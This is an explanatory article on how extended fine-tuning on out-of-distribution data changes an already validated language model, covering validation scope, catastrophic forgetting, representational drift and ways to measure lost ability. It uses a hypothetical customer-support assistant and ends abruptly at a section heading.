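# Extended fine-tuning on out-of-distribution data: what it does to a validated model and how to validate the model again

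## What a validation covers and how fine-tuning can leave it

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Those probabilities are determined by several billion numbers, called weights, which developers set in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a huge mixed collection of text. In fine-tuning, a developer trains it further on a smaller collection chosen for a purpose, such as answering customers or writing code. People then test the model and decide, based partly on the results, whether to put it into use.

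Training often resumes after that decision. When a company wants a tested model to do something else as well, it fine-tunes the model again, sometimes for a long time and on data quite unlike anything in the tests. The old test results then come from weights that are no longer in use. They may still be a fair guide to the new model, or they may be badly wrong, and no one can tell which from those results alone.

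### A claim with four parts

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines validation as confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". NIST takes this definition from ISO 9000:2015, a quality-management standard, and also uses it for AI in its AI Risk Management Framework. Under this definition, a model can be validated only for a specific use.

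A specific use of a language model is defined by the model's weights, its inputs, the settings it runs under, and the thresholds it must reach on given measures. The validation scope is the written statement of all four, and the validated regime is the set of conditions that statement describes. Test results are evidence of how the model behaves within that regime, but at most weak evidence of how it behaves outside it.

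*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, a network of ten governments' AI evaluation bodies, tells evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring, because the definition "bounds the scope of the claims" that the results can support. It also asks them to record the model version, the company serving the model, the prompt templates, the scoring configuration and the inference settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen. The guide warns that two providers can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one stores the weights at lower precision. There is no settled template for defining and recording evaluations yet. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations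 as "only beginning to emerge".

A hypothetical running example illustrates the four parts. A software company uses an assistant with 8 billion parameters (weights) to answer customers' support questions. Its engineers tested one checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, on 2,000 open-answer questions, where the model writes its answer freely and a grader marks it right or wrong. The checkpoint got 1,600 right, or 80%. The engineers also ran a refusal test, a set of harmful requests that the assistant should decline. Finally, they built an activation probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations (the numbers passed between its layers) to score how likely a request is to be harmful. The probe had an AUC of 0.95.

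AUC stands for "area under the ROC curve". Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes it as a number between 0 and 1 for how well a classifier separates two classes, where 1.0 is perfect separation and 0.5 is what random scores would give. It is also the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. At 0.95, the probe ranks about 95 in 100 such pairs correctly. AUC covers all possible alarm thresholds, so it doesn't show how well the probe works at the one the company uses. If every score fell by the same amount, the AUC would stay at 0.95, but an alarm still set to 0.8 might never go off. The alarm threshold therefore belongs in the validation scope along with the AUC.

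The company then fine-tunes the assistant with twenty passes through 51,200 engineering log records, each paired with an engineer's diagnosis. The logs consist of timestamps, error codes and nested fields, a format that appears in none of the validation tests.

### New inputs and new weights

Two quite different things can carry a model out of its validated regime, and people often run them together.

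In one case, the weights stay the same and the inputs change. Suppose the company never fine-tunes the assistant, but customers start pasting raw logs into the chat. The 80% still holds for support questions, but the company has no result for logs. How much this matters depends on how far the new inputs are from the old ones. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey from 2025, reports that language models tolerate mild changes of input fairly well because their training data are so broad, but that performance can drop abruptly when the inputs switch to another language or to highly specialised jargon.

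In the other case, the inputs stay the same and the weights change. The company fine-tunes on logs, but customers keep asking the same questions as before. Every test item still represents the traffic, but the 80% was measured on the old weights. The company can fix this only by running the new weights on the old questions, not by writing more test questions about logs.

Fine-tuning on shifted data tends to change both the model's weights and its inputs. The company trains the assistant on logs because it wants engineers to use it for logs, but the new weights also serve customers. The old validation covers the old weights on support questions, and the fine-tuning team will naturally test the new weights on logs. No one is naturally responsible for testing the new weights on support questions, so a loss there can go unnoticed.

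Hupkes and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed 449 papers on how language systems cope with new data. They distinguished between testing a model instance, which is one fixed set of weights, and testing a training procedure, which may produce many sets of weights, and found that few studies test individual fine-tuned instances. If research shows that a fine-tuning method usually preserves earlier abilities, the company can reasonably expect its own checkpoint to keep them, but that evidence is about the method and doesn't replace a test of the checkpoint.

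The loss of old abilities through new training is called catastrophic forgetting. The name goes back to a 1989 experiment by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, which French (1999) describes in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. They trained a small network on the 17 "one's" addition facts (1+1 up to 9+1, and 1+2 up to 1+9) until it answered them all correctly, then trained it on the 17 "two's" facts alone. Within one to five passes, its score on the one's facts fell from 100% to 20%. Five passes later it was 1%, and after 15 passes the network got none of them right. In a comparable 1959 test using pairs of words, people forgot gradually.

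McCloskey and Cohen, and independently Roger Ratcliff, attributed the forgetting to the way a network stores everything in one shared set of weights. Sharing weights also lets the network generalise, so nobody can simply design the problem away. French's review describes two later findings that are relevant to present-day models. Networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn the old material very quickly, which suggests that some of it had survived, though other work found deeper forgetting. And when researchers first trained a network on a broad random sample from a highly regular domain, later learning in that domain no longer caused catastrophic interference. Pretraining is roughly this kind of broad first training on a vast scale, so one would expect a large language model to forget less severely than the 1989 network. Even so, the 2024 review *Continual Learning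 and Catastrophic Forgetting* still describes deep networks as almost completely lacking the human ability to learn one thing after another.

Forgetting is the drop in performance after further training, measured against the reference model, which here is the validated version. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (2026) mathematically analyzes a model that is fine-tuned on out-of-distribution data and then re-tested on its original domain. It defines forgetting as positive when performance on that domain drops and negative when it improves. Training on logs might conceivably make the assistant better at support questions about error messages and worse at those about billing.

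### Out of which distribution?

"Out-of-distribution" means "different in kind from some other set of data", so the term is meaningless unless we name that set. We could compare the engineering logs with at least four sets, and whether the logs count as out-of-distribution depends on which one we choose.

| Reference set | Are the engineering logs out-of-distribution? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Probably not, since public code sites and forums are full of logs, but the company cannot check unless it has the data |
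| Fine-tuning data | No, they are the fine-tuning data |
| Validation tests | Yes, no test item has this format |
| Deployment traffic | No for the engineers, yes for the customers |

The support questions are the core of the validated regime, but they are out-of-distribution relative to the fine-tuning data. Much of the research uses "out-of-distribution" in this sense. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, trained models on a card game in which the player combines four cards into an equation that equals 24, and the jack, queen and king all count as 10. Their out-of-distribution test was the same game with those cards counting as 11, 12 and 13. The pretraining data surely included playing cards, but the fine-tuning data lacked this rule.

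Pretraining data are the hardest reference set to use because they are so large and often secret. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on machine-written children's stories with almost no spelling mistakes, so text with typos was clearly out-of-distribution. Nobody can do this for a commercial model. Hupkes and colleagues found many studies that assumed a shift between training and test data without checking for one. The opposite mistake is to treat a good benchmark score as proof of robustness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the benchmark may just resemble the pretraining data.

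It also matters whether only the inputs have shifted, as when logs replace questions, or whether the right answer to the same input has changed. A customer who writes "connection refused" needs a friendly list of things to try, while an engineer who writes it needs a terse diagnosis. Fine-tuning on the engineers' answers then trains the model away from the behaviour that scores well on the support test, at least if nothing in the prompt shows who is asking.

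### How training changes the weights

Training repeats one small operation many times. The program takes a batch of examples, runs them through the network and computes the loss, a number for how badly the network's probabilities fit the examples. In next-token prediction the loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.2 costs 1.61, and a probability of 0.9 only 0.11. An algorithm called backpropagation then computes the gradient, which shows for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew. The program moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

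$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(w_{\text{old}})$$

Here *L* is the loss on the batch, ∇*L* is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, which scales the update. Each update is a step, and one pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. Google gives the example of a dataset of 1,000 examples in batches of 50, which takes 20 steps per epoch. The hypothetical company has 51,200 log records and uses batches of 256, so each epoch takes 200 steps and twenty epochs take 4,000.

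The loss is computed only on the current batch and has no term that penalizes changing weights that matter for other tasks. If changing a weight lowers the loss on logs, training will change it, even if that weight matters for billing questions.

Fine-tuning usually uses a lower learning rate than pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) puts the difference at one to two orders of magnitude and gives the example of the open model OLMo 2, whose learning rate peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in fine-tuning. These smaller steps still add up over a long run. With Adam, a widely used update rule, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, however small the gradient has become, so the weights can keep moving after the loss has nearly stopped falling.

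Four kinds of further training come up constantly:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to reproduce given example answers. Lambert notes that the loss is the same as in pretraining, except that developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of it. The hypothetical company's model therefore learns to write diagnoses and not to write logs.
- **Continued pretraining** is next-token prediction on raw text, with every token counting. Had the company fed in bare logs without diagnoses, it would have been doing this.
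- **On-policy reinforcement learning (RL)** has the model write its own answers, scores them, and makes the better ones more probable.
- **LoRA**, short for "low-rank adaptation", leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small added set. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA at rank 16 trains two thin tables with some 131,000 numbers between them and adds their product to the original. Taking the added set away restores the reference model exactly. While it is in place, the model is a different version and the old results belong to the old one.

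Unlike the other three, LoRA concerns which weights are updated rather than what the model learns from, so a developer can combine it with any of them.

The difference between SFT and on-policy RL is plain in their loss functions, which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set side by side:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\beta}\,[\log \pi(y \mid x)] \qquad L_{\text{RL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}\,[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)]$$

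In both, *x* is a prompt from the training set *D*, *y* is an answer, π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives to that answer, and 𝔼 stands for an average. In SFT the answers come from an outside source, π<sub>β</sub>, such as the company's engineers, and the model may hardly ever have written such answers itself. In RL they come from the model. The advantage *A* is positive for an answer that scored better than the model's other answers to the same prompt and negative for one that scored worse. RL therefore mostly changes how often the model gives answers it could already produce, whereas SFT can move the model far from its original behavior.

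### How far apart two models are

To say how far, one needs a measure, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two sets of probabilities *P* and *Q* over the same tokens it is

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Suppose the hypothetical assistant has to finish the sentence "The upload failed because the file was", and only three tokens are possible. The reference model gives "large" a probability of 0.7, "locked" 0.2 and "corrupt" 0.1. After some training on logs, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The KL divergence from the reference model to the new one has three terms, 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.236, 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) = −0.081, and 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.069. They sum to 0.085 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Identical distributions would give zero. Swapping the two models gives 0.092, so anyone reporting a KL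 divergence has to state the direction. If the new model gave "large" a probability of zero, the divergence from the reference model to the new one would be infinite.

For whole models, researchers average the KL divergence over many prompts, and the choice of prompts matters as much as it does for any other test. Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new task and found that it predicted how much the model had forgotten elsewhere, so this estimate of forgetting requires no old test data. However, KL divergence measures how much the model's output probabilities changed, not whether its answers became more accurate. In the example above, it would be the same whether "large" or "corrupt" was the true reason for the failed upload.

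### When fine-tuning is extended

"Extended" could mean many steps, many epochs, or training that continues after the model has learned the new task. Step and epoch counts are easy to report but hard to interpret on their own. The company's 4,000 steps could equally be one pass over 1,024,000 different records, and 4,000 steps at a tiny learning rate may change the weights less than 400 steps at a large one. Training after the model has learned the task matters most for an old validation, because it risks the model's earlier abilities for little gain.

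In the card-game experiment, one of the two models that Jin and colleagues trained, an 11-billion-parameter Llama, had mastered the answer format by checkpoint 50. Its accuracy under the changed card values rose until about checkpoint 140 and then declined, while accuracy under the trained rule kept improving and the loss on held-out examples of that rule kept falling. *RL Is Neither a Panacea nor a Mirage* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which out-of-distribution loss reached its lowest point after about 100 steps of SFT, then climbed almost in a straight line and finished above where it began. Early stopping, the standard safeguard against overtraining, ends training when the loss on held-out data starts to rise. It would never have triggered here, because the held-out data came from the new task and the loss on them never rose.

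Both studies used reasoning tasks, and the turn will come at a different step depending on the learning rate and the data. The definition is also hard to apply when accuracy on the new task keeps rising slowly, because no obvious step marks the task as learned. The practical solution is to set a target for the new task before training and to count every step after the model reaches it as extended fine-tuning.

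Those extra steps can change the model in ways that don't show in the new task's scores, or in the outputs at all. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small model on English and French, then continued training it on English alone. The model almost completely stopped producing French well before step 100, but its internal handling of French broke down only later.

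A long run usually produces several checkpoints, and the developer keeps one. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) could not establish that their selection rules beat keeping the last checkpoint. Choosing well would not solve the problem anyway, because any checkpoint the hypothetical company keeps from its 4,000 steps is a different model from the one that scored 80%.

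## What happens inside the model as training continues

Suppose the support assistant scores 60% after its 4,000 steps on logs, down from 80% at the validated checkpoint. The ability it lost may have been erased, meaning that the new weights no longer hold the information needed to answer the questions it now gets wrong. It may instead have been suppressed, meaning that the weights still hold this information but the model doesn't use it in its answers. A little retraining usually restores a suppressed ability, while the company would have to teach an erased one again from the data. The distinction also matters for abilities that a developer wanted to remove, because suppression leaves them in the weights.

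### Suppressed or erased

A low test score doesn't show whether a model has lost a fact or still holds it but fails to produce it. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then fine-tuned it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions dropped from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then retrained each checkpoint for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining included none of the tested facts, so the model could only answer from what its weights had kept. Checkpoints from the first 150 steps got nearly everything right, and the final checkpoint still got 96%.

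Researchers can also look at a model's representations, the patterns of internal activations by which it encodes its inputs. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property of the input from those activations. In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026), an image network's accuracy on its first task fell to zero after it learned later ones, yet a probe on its last block of layers kept 76% of its previous accuracy, and probes on the three earlier blocks lost none. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) reports that a linear correction of an image network's features restored most of the lost accuracy on an old task, but not all of it, so some of what the network had learned was no longer recoverable this way.

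The same thing happens in language models when the forgetting is deliberate. *Unlearning* is training meant to remove chosen content, and *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) found that a single round of it left the models' representations almost unchanged.

Probes show that information is present, but not that the rest of the network can still use it. Retraining gives evidence closer to what a developer wants to know, though it changes the weights again. Neither method, applied to one checkpoint, shows how long a suppressed ability will last if training continues.

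### An artificial language with half its rules deleted

Luo and colleagues studied this in a language simple enough for them to know every rule. Each "sentence" starts from a single hidden symbol. A rule expands that symbol into a pair of symbols, further rules expand each of those into a pair, and after four levels there are 16 visible tokens. The main experiment used 24 symbols, and every symbol at every level had six interchangeable expansions, rather like synonyms. No two symbols shared an expansion, so one can recover the whole tree of expansions from the tokens.

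They pretrained a transformer with 12.6 million weights on this language for a million steps. Then they deleted three of the six expansions of every symbol and continued training on sentences that used only the other three. The training did not explicitly penalise the deleted expansions.

The researchers measured outputs by having the model write sentences and counting how often it used a deleted rule. They measured representations by replacing one expansion in a sentence with a deleted synonym and comparing the model's activations on the two versions. A similarity near 1 meant the model still encoded the deleted expansion as equivalent to the ones in use. They also trained linear probes to identify hidden symbols from sentences that used only the remaining rules, then tested the probes on sentences that used deleted rules.

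The share of deleted rules in the model's own sentences quickly fell from one half to almost zero, starting with the rules closest to the visible tokens. The time this took at level ℓ grew roughly as $k^{\ell/2}$, where *k* is the number of expansions kept. With three kept, the top level should take about five times as long as the bottom one. The researchers derive the formula from the strength of the statistical link between a token and the hidden symbol above it, but their derivation strictly covers only the bottom level. It is still an open problem why the formula also fits the higher levels.

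The representations hardly changed during this time. When a sentence contained deleted rules but its next token followed a remaining rule, the model still predicted that token almost optimally. The similarity dropped only after orders of magnitude more training steps, and the model's predictions from such sentences got worse at about the same point.

In between, prompting didn't bring the old behaviour back. When the model was given the first half of a sentence written partly with deleted rules, it nearly always completed the sentence with the remaining rules. The completion usually fitted the first half, so the model was still interpreting the deleted rules correctly. Much later, it began to produce completions that did not fit. An output test that only counted uses of deleted rules would have given nearly the same result in both periods.

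### Why the two changes run at different speeds

How far a weight moves over many small steps depends on whether the steps go in the same direction. With Adam, the update rule described earlier, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate η. If every step goes the same way, the weight moves ηt in *t* steps. If the directions are random, most of the movement cancels. The average squared distance grows by η² per step, so the typical distance after *t* steps is η√t. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, 10,000 steps would move a weight by 0.1 if they all went the same way and by 0.001 if their directions were random.

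Now suppose that the weights have to move some distance *d* before a change becomes visible. Solving for the number of steps gives

$$t_{\text{steady}} = \frac{d}{\eta} \qquad\qquad t_{\text{noise}} = \left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^2$$

Luo and colleagues propose that suppression is steady because every batch pushes the model towards the remaining rules. But the training data contain no deleted rules, so on average nothing pushes the representations of those rules, and only random differences between batches move them. This slow change in a model's representations is called representational drift.

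Suppose that at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the outputs change after 1,000 steps and the representations after 100,000. Cutting the learning rate tenfold makes the first change take 10 times as many steps (10,000) and the second, because of the square, 100 times as many (10 million). A developer who cuts the learning rate tenfold and trains ten times longer to compensate gets the same steady movement as before, but the noise moves the weights only about a third as far (1/√10).

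The researchers tested the idea by fine-tuning at learning rates (η) of 3 × 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁴. The three curves for deleted-rule use overlapped when plotted against steps multiplied by η, while the curves for representations overlapped only when plotted against steps multiplied by η². The total distance of the weights from their starting point also grew roughly as √t late in training, as expected from accumulated noise.

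In another experiment, a modified loss stopped lowering a token's probability once it was already very low. The model's use of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value instead of continuing to fall, but the representations decayed exactly as before. Continued suppression of the outputs therefore can't be the cause of the decay.

Two common additions to training altered the slow change but did not affect the fast one. The first pulls every weight back towards its pretrained value at each step. When this pull was strong enough, the representations survived runs of up to 10 million steps, although the model stopped using the deleted rules just as quickly as it did without the pull. The second is weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero and therefore away from their pretrained values. It takes effect over about 1/(ηλ) steps, where λ is its strength. When this time was shorter than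 the time the noise needed to destroy the representations, weight decay destroyed them sooner. At η = 10⁻⁵ and λ = 0.1, a common setting, weight decay takes about a million steps to take effect, so it would hardly matter in the hypothetical company's run of 4,000.

### Dropping French

In the English–French experiment mentioned earlier, Luo and colleagues first pretrained a 34-million-parameter model on documents whose sentences switched at random between the two languages, then trained it on English only. To measure representations, they compared the model's encoding of each sentence with its encoding of a copy whose words they had shuffled. If the two encodings are very similar, the model no longer represents the sentence's meaning. For French, this similarity rose sharply only after about step 100, well after the output had changed.

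When French was put back into the training data, the model's recovery speed depended on how long it had trained on English alone. Starting from step 100 of the English-only training, it returned almost immediately to the level of the original bilingual model. Starting from step 1,000 or later, it needed nearly as much training as a model that had learned only English and never seen French. A model that had seen neither language took longer still, so most of the remaining head start came from having learned English.

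In the artificial language, too, the model relearned the higher-level rules much faster before drift than after it. But slow relearning doesn't prove that the representations were erased, because relearning times began to rise while the probes still showed intact representations. They rose because longer training had suppressed the outputs further.

The English–French run used a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵. If the square rule held exactly, drift that began at step 100 would begin at step 3,600 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, just within the company's 4,000 steps. This calculation can't predict when drift would begin in the company's model, because an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on logs will have a different starting constant, and the researchers tested the square rule only in the artificial language. But an ordinary fine-tuning run may be long enough for the slow change to begin.

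English and Turkish gave similar results. The same team also fine-tuned two larger models, the 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameter versions of the open coding model Qwen2.5-Coder, on Python files that all used one style of indentation or string formatting. They found a similar separation only in limited cases.

### When the data bring new rules

These main experiments are a limited guide to the support assistant, most importantly because they narrowed the data by removing half the rules and adding none. The engineers' logs, by contrast, include answers that the model has not learned to give.

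In an appendix to the study, the researchers replaced all the rules at one level with newly drawn ones and fine-tuned the model for 1.25 million steps. After a quick adjustment, it predicted about as well as a model that had learned only the levels below the change. It then relearned the changed level and everything above it, one stage at a time, so a change at the top affected only the top level. Changing the bottom level reduced the model to nearly random guessing, and recovery took longest. The probe used the new rules, so the result shows how the model adapted to them but not whether it had erased the old ones.

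In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) pretrained a transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B. For each kind of question, such as a person's home town, they randomly split the possible answers into two halves, one for each group. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of the facts about group A collapsed well before the model had learned the new facts. It partly recovered, although no facts about A had reappeared in training, then declined slowly and permanently. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly for both groups, without a collapse.

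One proposed explanation is that the questions about old and new people look alike, so when the new examples all push the model towards the same half of the answers early in training, they also shift the representations of the old questions. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, but the whole group moves to where the output layer favours the wrong half. The network also rescales every representation to a fixed length, so as the shared shift grows, the part that distinguishes one person from another shrinks. Once the model has learned the new people individually, this shrinkage makes the new answers worse too, and training reverses much of the shift.

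To check this, Palit and colleagues subtracted the average shift from the model's output scores. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. The timing also fits this explanation. The number of training steps before the lowest point varied by a factor of three with the learning rate and batch size, but accuracy on the new facts at that point was always nearly the same.

They repeated the experiment with OLMo 2 1B, an open model pretrained on ordinary text, and tracked its recall of real facts it already knew. When the new facts were about invented people with random attributes, recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, recall of the old facts kept declining even after the model had learned every new one. An invented person's name gives no clue to their attributes, but a product's type hints at its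 maker, so with products the shared shift remains useful and training does not undo it. Most of the old facts were still in the model. Removing only the strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of them, with some loss of the new facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

Engineering logs are surely more like the products, since an error code gives a lot of information about the likely diagnosis. If the result carries over, the company shouldn't expect the assistant's old answers to return just because training continues. But the result comes from one model with one billion parameters, and the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways.

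When the data contain new facts, the slow decline may also have a different cause. Luo and colleagues attribute it to noise, whereas Palit and colleagues find in a simplified model that each old fact moves towards the answers of the new facts it most resembles. That would be a steady drift, which takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η rather than 1/η². Until someone settles this, it would be unwise to count on a tenfold cut in learning rate to delay the decline a hundredfold.

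In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether the early collapse causes the later loss of existing abilities. They fine-tuned three speech-recognition models on five Chinese dialects. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, recognition collapsed in all three models within the first few updates. Two of them recovered quickly and learned the dialects well, but stayed worse at Mandarin than before. When the researchers steered the early updates in these two models to prevent the collapse, Mandarin recognition still declined later, towards the same poor level. The loss on held-out data had shown the collapse only weakly. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, one model learned the dialects with no collapse and almost no damage to its Mandarin.

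A checkpoint's bad score early in a run may therefore be temporary, and a recovery doesn't mean the old abilities are safe.

### An earlier explanation: distorted features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known earlier account of what fine-tuning does inside a network. It covers image classifiers, which can be divided into a feature extractor and a head. The extractor is the pretrained layers that turn an image into a set of numbers, and the head is the last layer, which turns those numbers into a label. For a new task, a developer attaches a new head, then either trains the whole network or keeps the extractor fixed and trains only the head, a method called linear probing.

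The argument works in a network with just three weights. The input has two parts, x₁ and x₂, and the model predicts v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where *v* is the head and the *b*s are the extractor. The correct answer is always 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has left b₁ = b₂ = 1, so setting v = 2 would make every prediction correct. Fine-tuning starts with v = 0, and x₂ is zero in all the fine-tuning data.

Linear probing can change only *v*. It raises *v* to 2, and the model is correct everywhere, including on inputs it has never seen.

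Full fine-tuning changes *v* and b₁ together until their product is 2. With very small steps, v² − b₁² stays constant at −1, so training ends with v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. b₂ stays at 1 because x₂ is always zero in the fine-tuning data, so b₂ gets no gradient. The model now fits the fine-tuning data perfectly, but on an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it gives 1.25 instead of the correct answer, 2. Fine-tuning has changed the extractor only for familiar inputs, which is the distortion in the paper's title, and the head fits only the changed part.

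Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for two-layer linear networks. If the pretrained features are good enough and the head starts out random or at zero, full fine-tuning has some error on unfamiliar inputs at every moment of training, so stopping early cannot remove it. They then compared the methods on real image datasets, with ten test sets that differed from the fine-tuning data:

| Training method | Accuracy on the same kind of images | Accuracy on shifted images |
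|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing, even when the stopping point was chosen by looking at the shifted test images, which a developer normally couldn't do. It did better than linear probing on two of the ten shifted sets, both close copies of the original data. On this theory, the combined method works because the head is already nearly right when the extractor starts to change.

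Later work has supported parts of this theory and undermined others. The theory predicts that features change more for familiar images than for shifted ones, and the original authors measured a small difference in one dataset (0.0188 against 0.0167). *Lipsum-FT* (2024) found no significant difference in CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, and in one dataset features changed more for the shifted images. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) agrees that starting with a trained head reduces the change in features, but attributes part of the benefit to the larger head weights that linear probing produces.

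*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) is less favourable to linear probing first. In its small network, the new task needs a feature that pretraining never supplied. Probing first only delayed the distortion, which ended up about as large as under full fine-tuning. Training the inner layer much more slowly than the output layer kept the distortion low. So did pulling the inner weights towards their old values, the same measure that preserved deleted rules in the artificial language.

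The original theorem is less relevant to the support assistant, because a language model that learns to write diagnoses keeps its pretrained output layer and has no random head to distort its features. It is more relevant when a developer attaches a new classifier to a language model and then trains the whole model.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network trained for very long on changing data can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting, which is the loss of what the network learned before. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image networks on thousands of equally hard tasks in a row, each of which required telling two kinds of object apart. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they were learning little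 better than a simple linear model, and sometimes worse. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) found a milder form in language models of 5 to 314 million parameters trained on eight languages in rotation. The three smallest models, of up to 27 million parameters, also showed it when the mix of languages never changed. Larger models took longer to show it, and extending the trend puts the onset at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with one billion parameters and 9 trillion for one with seven billion. The hypothetical company's whole run would total about half a billion tokens if a record averaged 500 tokens, so its fine-tuning is very unlikely to cause this. The pretraining of the model it started from might matter more. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that longer pretraining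 can leave weights more fragile, so that later updates do more damage.

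## How much ability is lost and how to count it

If the support assistant's score on the 2,000-question test falls from 80% to 60%, it now fails between 400 and 800 of the 1,600 questions that the reference model answered correctly. The range is this wide because the score shows only the net change, which is the number of questions newly wrong minus the number newly right. The loss is 400 if the model gained no new correct answers, and 800, or half of the 1,600, if it learned to answer all 400 questions that the reference model failed.

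The average can also stay the same when gains elsewhere offset a loss. Suppose that after a shorter run, the assistant fails 200 billing questions it used to answer correctly, 10% of the test, and correctly answers 200 questions about error messages it used to fail. The score stays at 80%, so comparing the two averages would not reveal that customers with billing questions now get worse answers.

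### Counting flips

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count item flips instead, meaning test items whose score changes between two versions of a model. They argue that pieces of knowledge are not interchangeable, since knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. For a test of *N* items, they define

$$F = \frac{\text{items right before, wrong after}}{N} \qquad\qquad BT = \frac{\text{items wrong before, right after}}{N}$$

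*F* is forgetting, and *BT* is backward transfer, the continual-learning term for improvement on old material. The average score changes by *BT* − *F*, so an unchanged average means only that the two are equal.

On multiple-choice tests, guessing produces flips too. A model that doesn't know an answer may guess right before fine-tuning and wrong afterwards, which looks like forgetting. To estimate how often this happens, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the *k* options at random. Random picks then produce one lucky right answer for every *k* − 1 wrong ones, so a model with accuracy *a* owes (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) of its score to luck. Multiplying the old model's share of lucky answers by the new model's error rate gives the forgetting expected from chance:

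$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1 - a_{\text{pre}}}{k - 1}\,(1 - a_{\text{post}}) \qquad\qquad F_{\text{true}} = \max(F - F_{\text{chance}},\, 0)$$

The paper's example is a test with four options per question, on which accuracy drops from 80% to 70% and raw forgetting is 10%. The old model got 20% wrong, so its lucky guesses make up 0.2/3, or 6.7%, of the test. The new model gets 30% wrong, so chance accounts for 0.067 × 0.3 = 2% of forgetting on the test, and subtracting this from the raw figure gives adjusted forgetting of 8%. The paper's text gives about 6%, which doesn't follow from its formula.

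Excluding lucky guesses, the old model answered 73.3% of the test correctly, so the 8% of the test that it lost is about 11% of what it could have lost.

The correction is probably too small. The formula assumes that the new model gets 30% of the lucky guesses wrong, as it does on the test overall. But the old model didn't know the answers to these questions, and the new one may well have to guess too. If so, it would get three quarters of them wrong, which raises the chance part to 5% and leaves only 5% as real forgetting. Harmon and colleagues found that their measure was highly correlated with a stricter one, which counts only items where runs with different random seeds agree. This shows that the two measures rank losses in much the same way, but the adjusted figures could still be the wrong size.

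The hypothetical company's test uses open answers, so lucky guesses are rare and the raw count needs no correction for them. But if the assistant samples its answers at random, even an unchanged model will flip some items between right and wrong from one run to the next. The company can run the reference model twice to count these flips, then use significance tests on flips to separate a real loss from this noise.

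### What public models lost

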